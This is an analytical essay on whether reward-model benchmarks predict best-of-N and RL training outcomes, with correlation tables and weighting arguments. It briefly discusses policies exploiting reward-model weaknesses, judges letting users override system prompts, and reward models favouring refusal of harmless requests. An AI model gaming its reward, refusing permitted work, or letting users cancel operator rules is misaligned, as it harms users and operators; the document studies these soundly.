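The scores predict best-of-N results fairly well. For training, the evidence is thinner and partly contradictory.

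### Best-of-N sampling

Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. A small open model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven public tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it scored highest, and the team graded those answers. Across the reward models, the average grade correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87.

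Scores in the Factuality domain best predicted the average result across the seven tests, and Math scores predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures the skills those domains cover.

The figure of 0.87 depends partly on the choice of a weak policy. Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger policies, but these answered so many questions correctly that the reward models had little to choose between. If 95% of a policy's answers are right, even a perfect reward model can add only five points to the accuracy of a random pick. With the stronger policies, results on the seven tests no longer correlated with one another. A developer with a strong policy should therefore expect a lower correlation than 0.87.

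Wen and colleagues tested IF-RewardBench on 300 new prompts. For each prompt, one of 16 language models wrote eight answers, and people marked which requirements each answer met. Fifteen judges and reward models each picked the best answer without a checklist. Each one's score was the average share of requirements that its picks met.

The table shows how well four benchmarks predict the order of these results. LLMBar and IFBench are older tests of judges. The figures are calculated from the published scores.

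| Benchmark | Somers' D with best-of-8 results |
|---|---|
| IF-RewardBench | 0.83 |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 0.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 0.61 |
| IFBench | 0.58 |

Of the 105 pairs formed by the 15 models, IF-RewardBench puts 96 in the same order as the best-of-8 results, and the RewardBench 2 domain puts 84 in that order. The gap of 0.22 between their correlations has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so IF-RewardBench is probably the better predictor here, though how much better is uncertain. For the 12 general models that also used a checklist, IF-RewardBench's checklist scores predict their checklist picks about as well, with a Somers' D of 0.78.

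The best-of-8 results are close together, ranging from 0.796 to 0.857, so their order could easily change. If every prompt had five requirements, meeting one more requirement across the 300 chosen answers would raise a result by 0.0007. Qwen-3-32B, at 0.819, would then be only about three requirements ahead of the Skywork reward model, at 0.817.

IF-RewardBench also had an advantage over the other three benchmarks because the new prompts went through the same procedure as its own, with the same kind of checklist and human verdicts and the same 16 models writing the answers. The test shows that the benchmark predicts how many requirements a chosen answer will meet, but it doesn't show whether users would prefer that answer. Wen and colleagues also argued for ranking whole groups of answers because training uses the whole ranking. Best-of-8 uses only the top-ranked answer, so their main argument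 remains untested.

Two smaller pieces of evidence differ. Zhou and colleagues report that RMB scores correlate positively with best-of-N results on outside tests, and more strongly than RewardBench scores do. The part of RMB that requires ranking one answer above several others predicted these results better than the part that uses pairs. Ma and colleagues found a rho of only 0.26 for Personalized RewardBench, but they tested six reward models, which is too few to conclude much.

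### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

Of these tests, only the PPE experiment had people judge the trained policies. Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO nine times, each time on preferences from a different reward model, and collected votes on Chatbot Arena. The votes give each policy a score similar to a chess rating. The last column shows how often the reward model prefers the right answer on PPE's checkable questions.

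| Reward model used in training | Score of the policy | 95% interval | Accuracy on checkable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 61% |
| None (untrained policy) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – |
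| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 61% |

Four of the nine reward models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, didn't improve the policy. The differences are also modest. The top row leads the bottom row by 44 points, which corresponds to winning about 56% of votes.

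Frick and colleagues then compared these scores with many measures from their benchmark. Pairwise accuracy on human votes was the best predictor. They report an overall correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark and the policies' scores, which rose to 0.80 when they rated each reward model by its weaker categories. Accuracy on the checkable questions was a weaker predictor, with a correlation, calculated from the table, of about 0.60, or about 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

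The human-preference measures had an advantage in predicting the final votes on the trained policies, because the benchmark's votes also came from Chatbot Arena, as did 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts. If Arena visitors like long answers with many headings, a reward model that rates such answers highly will score well on the benchmark and also train a policy that wins votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final votes for style, the human-preference measures predicted them slightly less well, while the measures based on checkable answers predicted them as well as before.

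### Why the failure of one rank correlation doesn't count against the others

Frick and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a reward model ranked PPE's 20 language models and the quality of the policy trained with it, whether they measured the ranking with Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho.

However, a reward model's mistakes about single answers can cancel out in a ranking of language models, whereas in DPO every wrongly ordered pair is a wrong training example. Frick and colleagues similarly suggest that measures of single pairs work better because they are more fine-grained.

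The best predictor in the PPE experiment was pairwise accuracy. Without ties, tau within prompts is the same measure on a different scale, so this rank correlation predicts the quality of the policies equally well. The experiment can't show whether ranking five or seven answers would predict policy quality better than ranking two, because PPE has only two answers for each vote.

### Why a good benchmark can look useless among the best models

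The original RewardBench did worse than PPE in this experiment. Its scores correlated negatively with policy quality, partly because Frick and colleagues looked for high performers on RewardBench when they chose the nine reward models.

A correlation shrinks when the models under comparison all have similar scores. If r is the correlation among all reward models, and a selected group has only a fraction u of the usual spread in benchmark scores, the correlation within the group is about

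r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation is 0.8 across all models, it falls to 0.32 among models with a quarter of the usual spread. With only nine models, a correlation that weak could easily come out negative by chance.

Developers may also have tuned their reward models to RewardBench, which would raise scores without improving the models. Malik and colleagues found some evidence of this. Scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those the team trained itself.

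### What a handful of models can show

Nine reward models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to transform r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. For a correlation of 0.80 and nine models, z is 1.10 and the standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.30 to 1.90, which corresponds to correlations from 0.29 to 0.96. A benchmark with a true correlation of 0.29 would be almost useless for choosing a reward model, and one with 0.96 would nearly replace the training run.

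| Correlation | Reward models | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 and best-of-16, 0.87 | 113 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| PPE and DPO, 0.77 | 9 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| PPE and DPO, weaker categories, 0.80 | 9 | 0.29 to 0.96 |

The first interval is too narrow because many of the 113 reward models are not independent. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for their study, and some differed only in the learning rate or the number of passes through the data.

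Choosing the best predictor from many candidates also tends to overstate its correlation with results. Frick and colleagues compared seven measures in seven categories of human votes, which gives 49 correlations over the same nine models. If the measures were all independent and had no predictive power, at least one correlation would still reach 0.77 about 30% of the time. The true chance is lower because the measures are closely related. Testing the chosen measure on a second set of policies, trained with other reward models, would show how much of the correlation remains.

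A useful confidence interval would require many training runs. For a correlation of 0.80 to have a lower limit of 0.70, a team would need about 75 independent reward models, each with its own training run.

### Training with PPO

Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against each of 17 reward models and averaged the results on nine tests. The policy scores 54.1 before this training. It scores 60.3 when trained instead with DPO on preference data that the team also used for many of its reward models.

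| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a Tulu model, suitable training data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from a Tulu model, labels deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from a Tulu model, other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

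The benchmark identifies very bad reward models. One that scored 6.1, far below the 25% expected from random choice, lowered the policy's score to 38.0. But once a reward model in the first group reached about 50, a higher score didn't improve the policy further. The nine policies in that group finished within 1.2 points of one another, and the best came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

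The team's reporting method may have made this plateau flatter. For each reward model, they tried various training settings and kept the best version of the policy saved at any point. A reward model that improves the policy steadily can therefore get the same result as one that improves it briefly and then ruins it, even though this difference matters in practice.

The correlation with PPO results depends almost entirely on which reward models are included. The following figures are calculated from the published results.

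| Reward models included | RewardBench 2 score and best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 score and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the three with reversed labels | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine in the first group | 0.72 | −0.26 |

Dropping three reward models that no developer would use turns a strong positive correlation into an equally strong negative one. The best-of-16 correlation also falls but remains positive.

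Other benchmarks do no better at predicting PPO results. Over the same 14 reward models, the correlation with PPO results is −0.81 for the original RewardBench, −0.72 for RM-Bench, −0.72 for PPE's checkable questions and −0.29 for PPE's human votes. Even testing a reward model directly in one use can mislead about another, since best-of-16 results have a correlation of −0.54 with PPO results. The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on best-of-16 but among the lowest on PPO.

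### Reward models and policies of different origin

Malik and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. In their experiment, PPO worked best when the language model behind the reward model had the same origin as the policy. The difference can be small. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, both started from the same Meta base model and differ only in their later training.

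The team found a second, weaker mismatch, between the prompts in the reward models' training data and those used in PPO. Two reward models were built on the matching language model but trained only on Skywork's preference pairs, whose prompts differ from those in PPO. These also produced worse policies than their benchmark scores suggested. To check whether an unlucky setting had caused the drop with the Llama-based reward models, the team repeated those runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the gap remained.

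It is unclear why a shared origin would matter. Reward models slightly favor answers from the language model they were built from, so a Llama-based one may push a Tulu policy toward answers that resemble Llama's instead of toward better ones. Because all 17 runs started from a Tulu policy, the experiment also can't rule out the simpler explanation that these three reward models were just bad for training. If a Llama policy also learned more from Tulu-based reward models than from Llama-based ones, a mismatch in origin couldn't be the cause.

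The PPE experiment doesn't show the same pattern. Its policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the Skywork reward model built from the same model did not improve it. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which has a different origin, raised its score by 26 points. Origin may matter less for DPO, in which the reward model scores only answers collected before training. In PPO, it scores new answers as the policy changes, and these may become less similar to the reward model's training data.

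Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to apply the data and training method of a high-scoring reward model to a language model related to their own policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself. This takes more work and loses part of the benchmark's benefit, because the new reward model has not been tested.

### Two experiments with even fewer models

To validate WEval, Ren and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three reward models, then tested the resulting policies on two collections of writing tasks. WritingBench gives a score out of 100, and Arena-Write compares each policy's answers with those of six strong models.

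| Reward model | WEval, tau × 100 | WritingBench | Arena-Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout-trained model, 7B | 94.6 | 64.4 | 26.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 85.4 | 62.1 | 24.70 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 61.2 | 23.53 |
| None (untrained policy) | – | 57.0 | 21.51 |

The order is the same in all three columns, and Ren and colleagues call their evaluation "highly predictive". But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so an unrelated benchmark would match the order of the training results by chance one time in six. The agreement between the two writing tests adds little evidence, because both measure the same three policies.

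The choice of base model could also explain this result. The two reward models that did better were both built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was also the policy, while the third, the Skywork model, was built from Qwen3. If the mismatch that hurt PPO also hurts GRPO, the Skywork model would have come last whatever its score on WEval.

Lai and colleagues made a stronger claim using a similar design. They trained Qwen3-8B as a policy with several generative reward models and averaged the results on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming, instruction following and chat. They then compared how well two benchmark scores predicted these averages. Label accuracy counts correct verdicts, while the fidelity score also requires sound reasons.

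| Pairs taken from | Correlation, label accuracy | Correlation, fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, human preferences with written reasons | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.220 | 0.963 |

Similar benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee similar results in use. The clearest evidence comes from two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which get 74.1% and 74.7% of verdicts right on HelpSteer3. Both gave the policy steadily higher rewards during training, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on the outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

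These results don't establish that the fidelity score is a much better predictor than accuracy in general. The correlations apparently cover seven reward models, and the gap between the two scores depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the HelpSteer3 correlations calculated from the published results are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, a difference too small to be reliable with six models. Those six are all versions of Qwen3, as is the policy, and Lai and colleagues trained four of them for this study. RRM-32B's failure may therefore be partly due to its different origin, as well as its unsound reasoning.

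### When the right order teaches too slowly

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and share the policy's origin, yet train the policy poorly because its scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze this case in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. According to Malik and colleagues' summary, training depends on both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of the scores it gives to the policy's answers.

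A small example shows why. Suppose a policy chooses among three answers with probabilities that depend on three adjustable numbers, one per answer. Raising an answer's number makes that answer more likely. Training changes each number in proportion to

push = probability of the answer × (its score − average score)

If all the scores are equal, every push is zero and the policy learns nothing. If they are nearly equal, it learns very slowly. More generally, the squares of the pushes can't add up to more than the variance of the scores.

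The table compares two hypothetical reward models. The policy starts by choosing each answer a third of the time.

| Answer | True quality | Score, first model | Push | Score, second model | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.52 | +0.003 | 0.9 | +0.089 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.122 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | −0.003 | 0 | −0.211 |

The first model has a perfect tau of 1. The second reverses the top two answers, which lowers its tau to 0.33. Yet the average quality of the policy's answers at first rises about 60 times as fast with the second model, because it steers the policy strongly away from the bad answer. With unlimited training time, the first model would give better results, since it leads the policy to the best answer and the second leads it to a slightly worse one. But real training runs stop long before that, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy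 would also cancel most of the first model's small effect.

Multiplying all of the first model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. But if the model gave nearly equal scores to answers to some prompts and very different scores to answers to others, multiplying them all by 50 would make training unstable on the second kind of prompt. GRPO adjusts the scale for each prompt separately by dividing by the standard deviation of each group. The first model's advantages would be +1.22, 0 and −1.22, as large as if its scores had been far apart. This helps when small differences in score are meaningful, but GRPO amplifies them just as much when they are noise.

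The variance in reward depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may clearly separate good essays from bad ones but give nearly the same score to 16 competent essays from a strong policy. Razin and colleagues conclude that different policies can need different reward models, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

Most benchmarks can't detect the problem, because they check only the order of the scores. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 is a partial exception. It checks that every right answer scores above every wrong one, and also whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If a prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, for example, the scores for "red" and a wrong answer should differ by more than the scores for "red" and "green". But this compares gaps within one set of prepared answers,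 so it doesn't show how far apart the scores for a particular policy's answers would be.

A developer can measure the spread of a reward model's scores without any training, by sampling a few of the policy's answers to each of several hundred prompts and scoring them. To compare two reward models this way, the developer first needs to put their scores on a common scale, for example by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over a fixed set of answers from many language models.

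## What an average over categories and requirements hides

A benchmark averages results from several categories into one number, and developers often use that number to choose a reward model. Malik and colleagues score each of RewardBench 2's six domains separately, then average the six scores with equal weight. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which also tests on PPE and RMB.

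### How the weights decide the order

In the 2025 RewardBench 2 results, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, used as a judge, ranks above QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a dedicated reward model. This ranking gives every domain the same weight. Giving every prompt the same weight instead would reverse the order.

| Domain | Prompts | Share of all prompts | Gemini-2.5-Pro | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 25% | 75.5 | 78.5 |
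| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 9% | 61.9 | 37.2 |
| Math | 183 | 10% | 89.8 | 70.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 24% | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| Focus | 495 | 27% | 80.5 | 95.4 |
| Ties | 102 | 5% | 81.1 | 83.2 |
| **Average, equal domains** | | | **79.5** | **76.7** |
| **Average, equal prompts** | | | **80.4** | **83.0** |

If a domain d has weight w(d), and the two models score a(d) and b(d), the gap between their averages is

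gap = sum over all domains of w(d) × (a(d) − b(d))

Gemini leads only in Precise Instruction Following and Math, by 24.7 and 19.8 points. The official rule gives these two domains a third of the weight, although they contain only 18% of the prompts. Gemini has the higher overall score when the two domains together get more than 24% of the weight, assuming they split it equally and the other four domains split the rest equally.

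The choice of weights affects much of the table. Of the 21 models listed, Gemini-2.5-Pro falls from 5th to 14th when every prompt counts equally, and Gemini-2.5-Flash falls from 7th to 20th. The top three keep their places. But the top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, beats only nine of the other 20 models in every domain. Each of the other 11 matches or beats it in at least one domain, so its lead over them depends on how the domains are weighted.

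If every domain has equal weight, one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Weighting every prompt equally instead favors the domains for which the benchmark's makers found more usable examples. Neither weighting reflects how often a particular developer's users ask for each kind of work.

Papers also differ in which domains they average. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits Ties because it doesn't fit the paper's test format, and uses the remaining 1,763 prompts in five domains. Omitting Ties from the 2025 results would move Claude 3.7 Sonnet from behind Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (75.4 to 76.1) to ahead of it (77.0 to 73.6).

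Ranking models by their lowest domain score would avoid choosing weights, but every model in the table scores lowest on Precise Instruction Following, so this rule would just rank them by that domain. Gemini would win by 61.9 to 37.2. If we instead measured each score against the other models' scores in the same domain, Gemini's weakest result would be Focus, where it is last of the 21 and 2.6 standard deviations below the mean. QRM-Gemma's weakest is 1.2 below, so QRM-Gemma would win.

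The scores also depend on how the team tested the judges. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each judge and reported the better result, which raises the judges' scores slightly. They note that some companies' safety filters may have blocked requests in the Safety domain, which could have lowered Gemini's score there.

### Opposite errors within one category

A category score is itself an average, and it can combine prompts that call for opposite behavior. RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues, has two groups of safety prompts. According to a summary of the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the first contains 284 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and the second contains 157 that only look harmful, which it should answer. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get every prompt in the first group right and every prompt in the second group wrong. Its safety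 score would be 64% if every prompt counted equally and 50% if the two groups did. A reader could mistake either score for mediocre performance on both groups.

RewardBench 2 may not detect a reward model that favors refusing even harmless requests. According to Malik and colleagues, each of its Safety prompts comes with one answer that declines and three that comply. A reward model that favored every refusal would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Most models in the 2025 table score above 90 on Safety, but we can't tell from these scores whether those models would also favor refusing a harmless request.

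### A higher average with worse results in use

Two of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained show how a strong result in one domain can hide a weakness that matters more in use. Both started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and were trained for one epoch at the same learning rate, one on the Tulu preference data and the other on Skywork's.

| | Tulu data | Skywork data |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 70.3 | 62.9 |
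| Precise Instruction Following | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| Math | 62.3 | 61.2 |
| Safety | 78.7 | 91.1 |
| Focus | 59.8 | 82.6 |
| Ties | 51.7 | 53.7 |
| **RewardBench 2 average** | **60.0** | **65.6** |
| **Best-of-16 result** | **53.6** | **49.2** |

The model trained on Skywork data has the higher average, mainly because of its Focus and Safety scores, but it picks worse answers in best-of-16 sampling. The best-of-16 tests don't measure what Focus covers, and the Factuality score predicts their results best. A developer planning to use best-of-N sampling for similar tasks would therefore have done better to look at Factuality than at the average.

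### A reversal inside a positive average

A negative rank correlation in one category means that the reward model tends to prefer the worse answer there, whereas a model with a merely low score is still often right. Wen and colleagues found negative correlations on 50 instructions in IF-RewardBench that come from an older test called IHEval. In many of these, the user contradicts the system prompt, which has priority. On these instructions, 14 of 16 judges and reward models had a negative tau-b when they ranked answers without a checklist.

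The last column of the table estimates the score on the other 197 instructions with a system prompt, assuming the published system-prompt score is a plain average over all 247.

| Model | Overall | All system prompts | The 50 from IHEval | Other system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.513 | 0.489 | 0.161 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 0.410 | 0.211 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.208 | −0.474 | 0.38 |
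| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.189 | −0.568 | 0.38 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | 0.039 | −0.489 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.129 | 0.035 | −0.454 | 0.16 |

GLM-4.6 gets most IHEval pairs wrong, which its overall score of 0.270 doesn't show. Its tau on them is −0.568, so it gets only about 22% right, if it has no ties and the calculation leaves out unordered pairs. On the other system prompts it does slightly better than on single messages, where it scores 0.359. The 50 IHEval instructions are therefore the main reason system prompts look hard for GLM-4.6, though they make up only 6% of the benchmark.

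In one published example, the system prompt requires three bullet points, four sections and at least two words in capitals, while the user asks for a blog post with five bullet points, two sections and no words in capitals. Gemini-3-Flash correctly described which answer followed which instructions, but chose the one that followed the user's because it was more useful for the task. In the Algiers example, which Gemini-3-Flash got right, GLM-4.6 also identified the conflict but gave priority to the user's request because it was more recent and more specific.

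These judges read the answers correctly but applied the wrong priority rule. A checklist removes this problem because it lists only the requirements that apply. GLM-4.6's score on system prompts rises from 0.189 to 0.409 with a checklist. Stating the correct rule in the judge's instructions might also help.

A policy trained on such preferences would learn that a user can cancel the system prompt by contradicting it. Suppose a bank's system prompt forbids recommending particular shares, and a user asks for a recommendation. The policy writes four answers. The reward model gives a score of 1 to each of the two that decline and 3 to each of the two that name a share. Under GRPO, the answers that follow the bank's rule get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1.

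GRPO rescales the scores for each prompt separately, so a rare kind of prompt can produce advantages as large as those from a common kind. How much the policy changes depends on how often such conflicts appear in the training prompts. The published examples concern only format, so the same judges might still favor responses that follow the system prompt when more is at stake.

### One reward model on three benchmarks

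Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B could be called the best reward model available in 2025, a mediocre one or the worst of its group, depending on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | 1st of 21 |
| IF-RewardBench, no checklist | 0.133 | 7th of 17 |
| WEval | 75.4 (tau × 100) | Last of 6 |

Part of the difference comes from which models the Skywork model is compared with. The judges that beat it on IF-RewardBench include Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, which are not in the 2025 table for RewardBench 2. When Wen and colleagues ran these two judges on the Precise Instruction Following domain, both also beat the Skywork model. Its last place on WEval is also uncertain because it depends on which model writes the answers.

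The rest comes from what each average includes. The Skywork model scores 98.4 on Focus and 96.7 on Safety, which together make up a third of its RewardBench 2 average. Its lowest score is 66.3, on Precise Instruction Following, the domain closest to what the other two benchmarks test. That is still the highest score in the table for this domain, so a ranking doesn't show that it is the model's weak point.

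WEval could have shown which requirements cause problems for reward models, because each of its requirements has a type. But Ren and colleagues don't publish any reward model's score by type, even though they criticize earlier benchmarks for not measuring performance on specific requirements.

They do report scores by requirement for the policies they trained. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with their own reward model raised its overall WritingBench score by 7.4 points, while its scores for meeting requirements rose by 11.7 points for length, 8.1 for format and 6.3 for style.

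WEval's existing answers could also provide scores by type for reward models. Take any two answers to the same query. For each requirement type t, let n(t) be the number of requirements missing from the second answer's prompt minus the number missing from the first's. A statistician could then fit

P(reward model prefers the first answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sum over types of b(t) × n(t)))

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. A large b(t) means the reward model reliably penalizes answers written without requirements of type t, and a value near zero means it barely penalizes them. The method uses all ten pairs per query, not just the one that isolates a single requirement. Pairs from the same query are related, so the uncertainty calculation should treat each query as one unit.

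### Whether the weakest category matters most

Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's weak categories predict training results better than its average does. They used accuracy on human votes in six categories of PPE: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and pairs of similar answers. They rescaled the scores in each category to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a hard category would not always be the weakest. They then summarized each reward model by a low, middle or high point among its category scores.

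Lower points in the score distribution predicted the quality of the trained policies better for nearly every measure the paper tested. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 near the low end. The paper suggests that a reward model has to be reliable on every kind of input, because a policy can exploit any weakness during training.

The following correlations with the nine policies' scores are calculated from the published accuracies, rescaled across the nine reward models. They differ slightly from Frick and colleagues' figures but follow the same pattern.

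| Summary of each reward model | Correlation with policy scores |
|---|---|
| Best of the six categories | 0.61 |
| Mean of the six | 0.71 |
| Worst of the six | 0.76 |
| Worst of seven, with "shorter answer won" added | 0.31 |

Frick and colleagues separately report accuracy on pairs in which voters preferred the shorter answer (last row). InternLM2-7B-Reward gets only 45.8% of these right, yet the policy trained with it ranked third. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gets 62.7% right, the highest score, but the policy trained with it ranked last. A bias toward long answers may have done no harm in this experiment because the visitors who judged the policies also tended to like long answers.

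The designers have a good reason to leave this group out, because it depends on how people voted rather than on what the prompt asked for. But the result shows how much a worst-category score depends on which categories they choose. The gap between 0.71 and 0.76 is also far too small to establish anything with nine reward models.

The proposed explanation fits PPO and GRPO better than DPO, the method Frick and colleagues used. During PPO or GRPO training, a policy can drift toward new answers that the reward model overrates. This can't happen in the same way with DPO, though a weak category could still do harm by supplying wrong training pairs. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train policies with both kinds of method, using reward models with equal averages but different worst categories.

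### The case for averages

If reward models that do well on one test also do well on the others, the choice of weights hardly matters. Malik and colleagues offer evidence that they do. They ran 17 reward models on five evaluations, and every pair of evaluations correlated at between 0.89 and 0.98.

These 17 models are a poor sample of reward models in general, though, because the team trained them all with similar methods and only two sources of preference data. The three trained on reversed labels score badly on everything, which raises every correlation. The last column of this table excludes them.

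| RewardBench 2 compared with | All 17 | Without the three |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The benchmarks with known right answers still agree fairly well. Agreement with human votes drops by almost half, so a good RewardBench 2 average is much weaker evidence of how well a model predicts what people prefer.

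Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench also agree less for models from other developers. Rankings can differ between other benchmarks too. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores higher than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2 (75.8 to 73.1) but lower on PPE's human votes (56.6% to 62.4%).

Two tests that measure the same skill can rank models similarly. Wen and colleagues report results for 15 models on both Precise Instruction Following and IF-RewardBench without a checklist. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is about 0.74, even though the models come from many developers. This supports averaging over similar tests, but not over skills as different as avoiding factual errors and keeping to a word limit.

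The second argument for averages is that scores for small groups are noisy. This especially affects the worst group's score, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low. Suppose a reward model is right 66% of the time in every group. The table shows the lowest score we should expect, using a normal approximation.

| Groups | Prompts in each | Standard error (points) | Expected lowest score |
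|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 7.5 | 58% |
| 6 | 160 | 3.7 | 61% |
| 20 | 160 | 3.7 | 59% |
| 20 | 8 | 16.7 | 35% |

With 20 groups of only eight prompts each, a reward model with no real weakness would appear to have a severe one by chance. Benchmark developers should therefore test an apparent weakness on new prompts before anyone acts on it.

Statisticians have a compromise between trusting a small group's score and ignoring it, which is to move the score partway toward the overall average:

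adjusted score = average + B × (group score − average)

B = (true spread)² / ((true spread)² + (standard error)²)

The true spread is the standard deviation of the real differences between groups. If it is 8 points and the standard error is 7.5, then B, the weight on the group's own score, is 0.53. With an overall average of 66%, a group score of 50% is adjusted to 57.5%. With more prompts, the standard error shrinks and the adjusted score stays closer to the measured one. The adjustment can also hide a real weakness that no other group shares, so the adjusted score should appear next to the original, not replace it.

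### What a benchmark should report

In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert, who co-wrote RewardBench 2, recommends choosing models by the "dimensions that matter most" to the user instead of by one overall score. That is possible only if the benchmark publishes enough detail. A hypothetical report on 600 answer pairs, each decided by one requirement, might look like this:

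| Requirement type | Pairs | Accuracy | 95% interval | Weight, equal types | Weight, one developer's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 150 | 52% | 44–60% | 25% | 40% |
| Format | 150 | 78% | 71–85% | 25% | 20% |
| Content | 200 | 84% | 79–89% | 25% | 30% |
| Style | 100 | 71% | 62–80% | 25% | 10% |
| **Average** | **600** | | | **71%** | **69%** |

The interval for length includes 50%, so there is no good evidence that this reward model can tell whether an answer keeps to a length limit. The two averages are close to each other, and neither gives any sign of this problem. A developer whose users often set word limits should look for another model or check length with a program.

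Readers can use the number of pairs and the interval to judge whether a low score is likely to be real. The weights let them see which types affect the average most and recompute it with their own weights. The report should also name the worst group from a list that the designers fixed before they saw any results. Otherwise, the designers could leave out a group with an embarrassing score or keep dividing the data until they found a group with a bad one.

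For rankings, a benchmark should report each group's tau and the number of ordered pairs used to compute it. It should also flag clearly negative taus separately, since a developer may be able to tolerate weak guidance on some prompts but not guidance in the wrong direction.

The most useful thing a benchmark's makers can add to an average is the reward model's score for every answer, along with the gold ranking and the labels for each prompt. Publishing these takes almost no extra work and lets anyone calculate a different average or examine a group that the designers never considered. Public answers do make it easier to train on the benchmark, so the makers could keep a second set of prompts private and use it to check the published scores.
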